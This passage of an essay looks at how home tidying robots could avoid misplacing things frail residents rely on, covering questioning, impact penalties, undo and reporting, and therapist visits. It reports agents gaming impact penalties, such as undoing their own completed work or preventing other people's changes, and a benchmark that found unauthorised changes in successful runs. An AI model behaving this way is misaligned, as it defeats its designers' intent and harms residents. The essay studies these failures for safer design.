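APRICOT's test for "well enough" counts objects without weighing the consequences of misplacing them. Suppose the robot has ten things to put away, and its plan puts a packet of tablets in the wrong place under one of the five equally likely preferences. The plan has a one in five chance of falling short by a tenth, so the expected shortfall is 0.02. This is below the 0.07 threshold for asking, so the robot would ask nothing. An engineer could fix this by giving the tablets more weight. The assumption that one of the five preferences is correct is harder to fix.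 If none of them involves the resident's bad shoulder, the robot has no reason to ask about it.

Answers also go out of date. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, tested agents that keep written notes on each user. In the household version, the agents fetched things or put them away for 40 simulated users, whose preferences then changed. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right from its notes alone.

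| Agent | After learning the first preferences | After a chance to learn the new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps no notes | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Learns from corrections afterwards | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the change, the agent that only asked did worse than the one with no notes. It stopped asking once it had a note that seemed to answer its question. In the same way, a home robot with a note that the mugs go on the top shelf could keep putting them there without asking, even if the resident's shoulder has stiffened since the note was written.

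Corrections solved the problem in the simulation because the users reported the agents' mistakes. Liang and colleagues also prove that when requests are otherwise unambiguous, an agent that updates its notes after its first error makes at most about one mistake per change of preference. That guarantee is good if the mistake is bringing the wrong drink, but less comforting with a walking frame, where one mistake may cause a fall. A resident also can't correct the robot if they haven't noticed that the telephone is gone.

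Tests with simulated users can't measure how much interruptions bother people, so Hu and colleagues' September 2026 study of EgoAsk, the smart glasses that ask about belongings, is useful because it involved real people. The 18 participants, aged 19 to 33, put away three boxes of five objects. In one round they decided what to tell the robot, in another the robot asked its questions after they had finished, and in another it asked through the glasses while they handled the objects. EgoAsk scores each missing fact from 0 to 2 for relevance to what the person is doing and from 0 to 2 for usefulness in later tasks. It multiplies the two scores and asks about the fact with the highest result, unless that result is zero.

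On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the burden of working out what the robot still needed to know at 4.67 when they had to do it on their own and below 3 when the robot asked questions. They had to think back less if it asked during the task (3.56) than afterwards (5.33). Questions during the task seemed to interrupt them more, though the evidence was weak. Overall workload was about the same in every round. Eleven people liked questions during the task best, five preferred them afterwards and two preferred no questions.

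One participant had moved on to other objects while the glasses were still asking about the first. Another heard that the robot had remembered an answer and asked, "What did you remember?" Hu and colleagues recommend that a robot repeat the fact it has stored, check whether it applies just once or is a lasting habit, and offer to undo it. That check would help with the telephone bill at the front of the kitchen table, which belongs there only until somebody pays it.

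The study did not measure whether what the robot learned was accurate. EgoAsk's scoring also does not account for harm, and it favours questions about whatever the person is handling. A robot using it may never ask a resident about a table she steadies herself on without thinking.

### Who can answer

EgoAsk could ask up to three questions about each object, or 300 in a living room with a hundred movable objects. Each question also makes the next one more tiresome. Suppose the first question of the day carries a penalty of 0.5 points, and the penalty rises by 0.1 with each later question. A robot facing a series of cases like the mug should then stop after four questions, because the fifth would carry a penalty of 0.9 for an expected benefit of 0.81. A tired resident may also start saying yes to everything, which is the more harmful kind of error.

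*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) suggests choosing the form of a request as well as its timing. The robot saves detailed questions for situations where it has most to learn, and elsewhere relies on responses that take less effort, such as approving an action. A home robot could also ask about the reason for an arrangement instead of about a single object. "Can you reach the top shelf?" could settle where six objects kept on low shelves should go, and it takes no more effort to answer than a question about one mug.

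A stroke can cause aphasia, a language impairment. A person with aphasia may understand a question but say "yes" when they mean "no", and a robot that takes spoken answers would then store the wrong one. The robot might do better to hold up the telephone, indicate two tables and let the resident point to the right one. It could also ask again, rewording the question so that the correct answer is reversed. If one answer in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, both answers will be wrong one time in a hundred. The true figure would probably be higher, because somebody who misunderstands a question once may misunderstand it again.

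When a resident has dementia, how far a robot should rely on their answer depends on the question. When Robbie asks Brian Marquis if he wants to exercise, the answer concerns what he wants at that moment. To say whether a chair in the corridor can go, a resident has to remember using it and predict whether they will need it again. A robot should give the resident's answer a lot of weight on what they would like now, but look for other evidence of what they will need. If the answer changes from day to day, the robot has good reason to leave the chair where it is. EgoAsk's participants were young and had normal hearing, so their experience is little guide to how these residents would manage.

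A carer can often answer when the resident can't, but may know different things. A care worker might know that the tablets are for noon but not which photograph the resident likes to see from bed. Carers also have wishes of their own, as Betty's cousin did. A robot should therefore record who gave each answer, rely on carers mainly for facts about medicines and equipment, and watch for signs that the resident disagrees, for example by putting an object back.

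Asking everyone doesn't help if they want different things. For example, a husband may need his walking frame beside his chair, where his wife may fall over it. If the robot compromised by leaving the frame halfway across the room, he couldn't reach it and she might still trip on it. The frame might fit on the other side of the chair, out of her way, but he would have to check that he can stand up from that side. The robot can point out the conflict and move the frame, but the couple have to decide where it goes, perhaps with a therapist's help.

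### Leaving things alone

If a robot can't get a reliable answer, the obvious fallback is to abstain, but current systems don't do this dependably. Collin and Ayub found that APOLLO's abstention score dropped from 0.52 in moderately complex rooms to 0.38 in the most complex ones.

Engineers can also make a robot reluctant to change things by building an *impact penalty* into its reward function. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, review these penalties, which share a general form:

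reward = task reward − μ × d(present state, baseline)

The baseline is the state the designer treats as safe, d measures how far the current state is from it, and μ (mu) sets how much that distance counts.

If the baseline is the room as the robot first found it, the robot loses points for changes other people make, so it has a reason to prevent them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes a simulated agent that interfered with sushi for this reason, although it could have reached its goal without interfering. When a resident swallows a tablet, the room changes permanently, so a robot with this penalty could score better by keeping the tablets away from them.

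Comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing removes that incentive, but can lead the robot to undo its own work. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls, then puts the vase back to reduce the penalty. A home robot might bring the telephone to the bedside, collect its reward and return the telephone to the hall.

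Some designers prevent this by comparing each state only with the one that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing in the previous moment. But then the robot has no incentive to put things back when it should, such as a dining chair it pulled out to vacuum under the table.

The measure of difference can also miss harm to the resident. One version, called attainable utility preservation, penalises changes in how well the robot could achieve a range of goals. Moving a walking frame to the wall hardly changes what the robot can do, since it can fetch the frame in seconds, but the resident may now be unable to stand up. To protect the resident, the penalty would have to cover what the *resident* can still do, and somebody would have to give the robot that information.

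The designer then has to choose μ. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that an agent does nothing if μ is too high and may cause harm if μ is too low. There may be no value in between that is both safe and useful, although designers usually hope for one.

These penalties also discourage changes that people want. In the battery test by Shah and colleagues, the penalties treated putting a fresh battery in the train as a side effect. In a home, a robot with these penalties would tend to leave the frayed mat in place and the letters on the floor.

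The calculation for the mug has the same bias if leaving an object always scores 0. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a resident relies on a rug to find her way, and the other scores are as before. Asking is worth 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the robot should leave the rug in place without asking. But if leaving a rug she doesn't need scores −10 because she could trip on it, the expected score for leaving the rug is 0.4 × −10 = −4, and the robot should ask.

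*HomeLoop* (2026), a benchmark published in November, tests AI models for both kinds of error as they run a simulated home robot. The models generally intervened wrongly more often than they failed to intervene. But Gemma frequently did nothing when it should have acted, so caution alone did not make a model safe. Gathering evidence was not enough either, since Astra, the highest-scoring model, photographed a tipped-over can but still shut off the water. Most tests took place in one simulated house, and on a matching mix of tasks, Gemma's success rate fell from 60% there to 42% in ten other homes. A level of caution that works in a manufacturer's test house may therefore be wrong elsewhere.

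### Undoing and reporting

A robot can make its mistakes less harmful by making them easy to reverse. Before it touches an object, it can record its exact position and angle. It can put the object in an open tray beside the resident's chair instead of in a drawer, and return it on request. It can also wait to move things until the resident is awake.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) classifies a side effect as reversible if the robot or somebody else can undo it. Moving a walking frame is reversible by that definition, but for a resident who needs the toilet at night, it is reversible only if the robot hears them call and brings the frame back in time.

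If residents catch nine out of ten of the robot's mistakes before any harm results, the expected loss from a wrong move falls from 100 points to 10. Moving the mug without asking is then worth 0.81 − 1.9 = −1.09, which is still worse than leaving it. But being able to undo a move makes unreliable answers much less of a problem. If one answer in twenty is wrong, asking about the mug is worth about −0.68 when mistakes are permanent and 0.17 when residents can catch most of them. The robot should therefore offer an undo as well as asking, especially when it doubts the answer.

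After tidying, a home robot should say what it moved and where, as in "The telephone is now on the hall table", because residents can't undo a change they don't know about. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading AI models on 201 tasks in simulated office software and found unauthorised changes in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The risk was highest when instructions were ambiguous, and "tidy the living room" is very ambiguous. A robot that reports only that the room is tidy could conceal the same kind of error.

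After a thorough tidy, such a report might list forty objects. Few people would listen to the end, so the robot could begin with medicines, aids and anything the resident uses every day. It would have to give the report aloud if the resident is blind and in writing if they are deaf. A resident with dementia may forget the report within minutes, so the robot should move as few of their things as possible.

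In a survey for *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), 77% of participants were willing to tolerate a household robot that sprayed water on the wall while cleaning the floor, and 74% would put up a protective sheet to prevent it. But water on a wall is a mild, visible problem, so the survey is weak evidence of whether people would accept losing something they need in order to stand up.

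### A set-up visit by a therapist

These safeguards would all work better if the robot had reliable information about what the resident can do. An occupational therapist could provide it in a visit before the robot starts work.

The therapist would assess the resident and the home much as in the English OTIS trial. The therapist and the resident would also sort the objects into those the robot must never tidy away (the walking frame, the telephone by the armchair and the chair on the way to the bathroom), those it may move after asking, and those it may move without asking. They would deal with hazards at the same time, because marking a frayed mat "never move" would keep it there indefinitely. Then they would watch the robot tidy the room.

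Some marks should depend on where the resident is instead of on a fixed spot on the floor. A walking frame moves with the resident, so the rule might be to keep it within reach of the seat they are using. If a visitor pushed the frame aside, a robot that refused to touch it would be no help.

The therapist would need to come back after a fall, a hospital stay or a change of walking aid, and at regular intervals if the resident has a progressive disease. Otherwise the list would go out of date, as the notes did in Liang and colleagues' tests. If the resident agreed, the robot could also suggest a visit when it noticed a change, such as the resident needing three attempts to get out of the armchair.

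The evidence for such a visit is indirect. The trials of therapists' home visits measured falls, with mixed results, and did not test whether a list of marked objects makes a robot safer. The closest robotics study, *Pack It My Way*, examined a human expert and a voice agent as go-betweens for a person and a robot. In one task, the participant had to explain where to put a soft object so that it would protect a fragile one from a heavy one. Passing on such a wish is simpler than finding out which furniture somebody leans on. A direct trial could compare homes with and without a therapist's list and count how often the robot moved something the resident needed. Such mistakes would be much more common than fractures, so the trial could be fairly small.

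The time these visits would take is a serious objection. A therapist who spent 1,600 hours a year only on these visits could cover 400 homes, with two two-hour visits to each, not counting travel and paperwork. Ten thousand homes would need at least 25 therapists. Many older people already find it hard to get professional help with their homes, and therapists who visited robot owners would have less time for everybody else.

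Therapists could reduce the cost by working over video. In the home of the Japanese woman with Alzheimer's disease, this gave nearly the same results as a visit. Health services or manufacturers could also reserve visits for residents who have fallen, use a walking aid, or have dementia or poor sight. Other residents could fill in a questionnaire like Meng and Carreno-Medrano's, which would help the robot tidy but wouldn't reveal that somebody uses the dining table as a handrail.

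Some residents will object to the list because it is close to a health record. Anyone who reads that a chair must stay in the corridor can guess why. The therapist could leave out diagnoses and write only rules, such as keeping everyday things between waist and shoulder height. The robot could store the rules in the home, as one of EgoAsk's participants wanted for personal data, and let the resident delete them. But a robot that has the rule without the reason won't be able to suggest a substitute if the chair breaks. Without a list, though, the robot would have to watch the resident for months to infer the same things, and two hours with a therapist may be less intrusive.

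For a frail resident, the visit seems worthwhile even though the evidence for it is indirect, because it would settle where to keep the things that would cause the most harm if misplaced. A resident who refuses the visit should still be able to have a robot, but it should leave many more things alone.

### Finding things without moving them

A robot can also help without rearranging anything. *RoboFind* (Liu, Quan and colleagues, September 2026) describes a robot dog that searches for a particular belonging for someone who is blind or has low vision. The robot doesn't need to infer why the object is where it is.

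The user teaches the system to recognize an object by recording four short videos on a phone, which guides them with speech and vibration. When they ask for the object, the dog starts searching from a simple description, such as "black umbrella". Each time it stops at a likely candidate, the software compares the camera image with up to eight stored pictures of the user's own umbrella. If the match is too weak, the dog keeps looking.

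The researchers ran 20 trials with ten objects in household settings. The dog found the right object in 17, ran out of time or broke off the search in two, and reported success in one after accepting the wrong brown chair. It would have been right in only five trials if it had stopped at the first candidate each time. On six of the objects, RoboFind succeeded in 10 of 12 trials, while GPT-6 Astra working alone succeeded in five. Successful searches took just under four minutes on average.

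The checking matters because a blind user can't easily tell that the dog has stopped at the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues report no trial with blind users and call for such studies. The system also doesn't help someone who knows where the telephone is but can't get to it.

Thomas, who had to sweep his cane around the floor to find his robot vacuum, could send a robot dog like this one to look for his shoes. The app would tell him when the robot had found them, but it doesn't yet describe where they are, so he would still have to find the robot.
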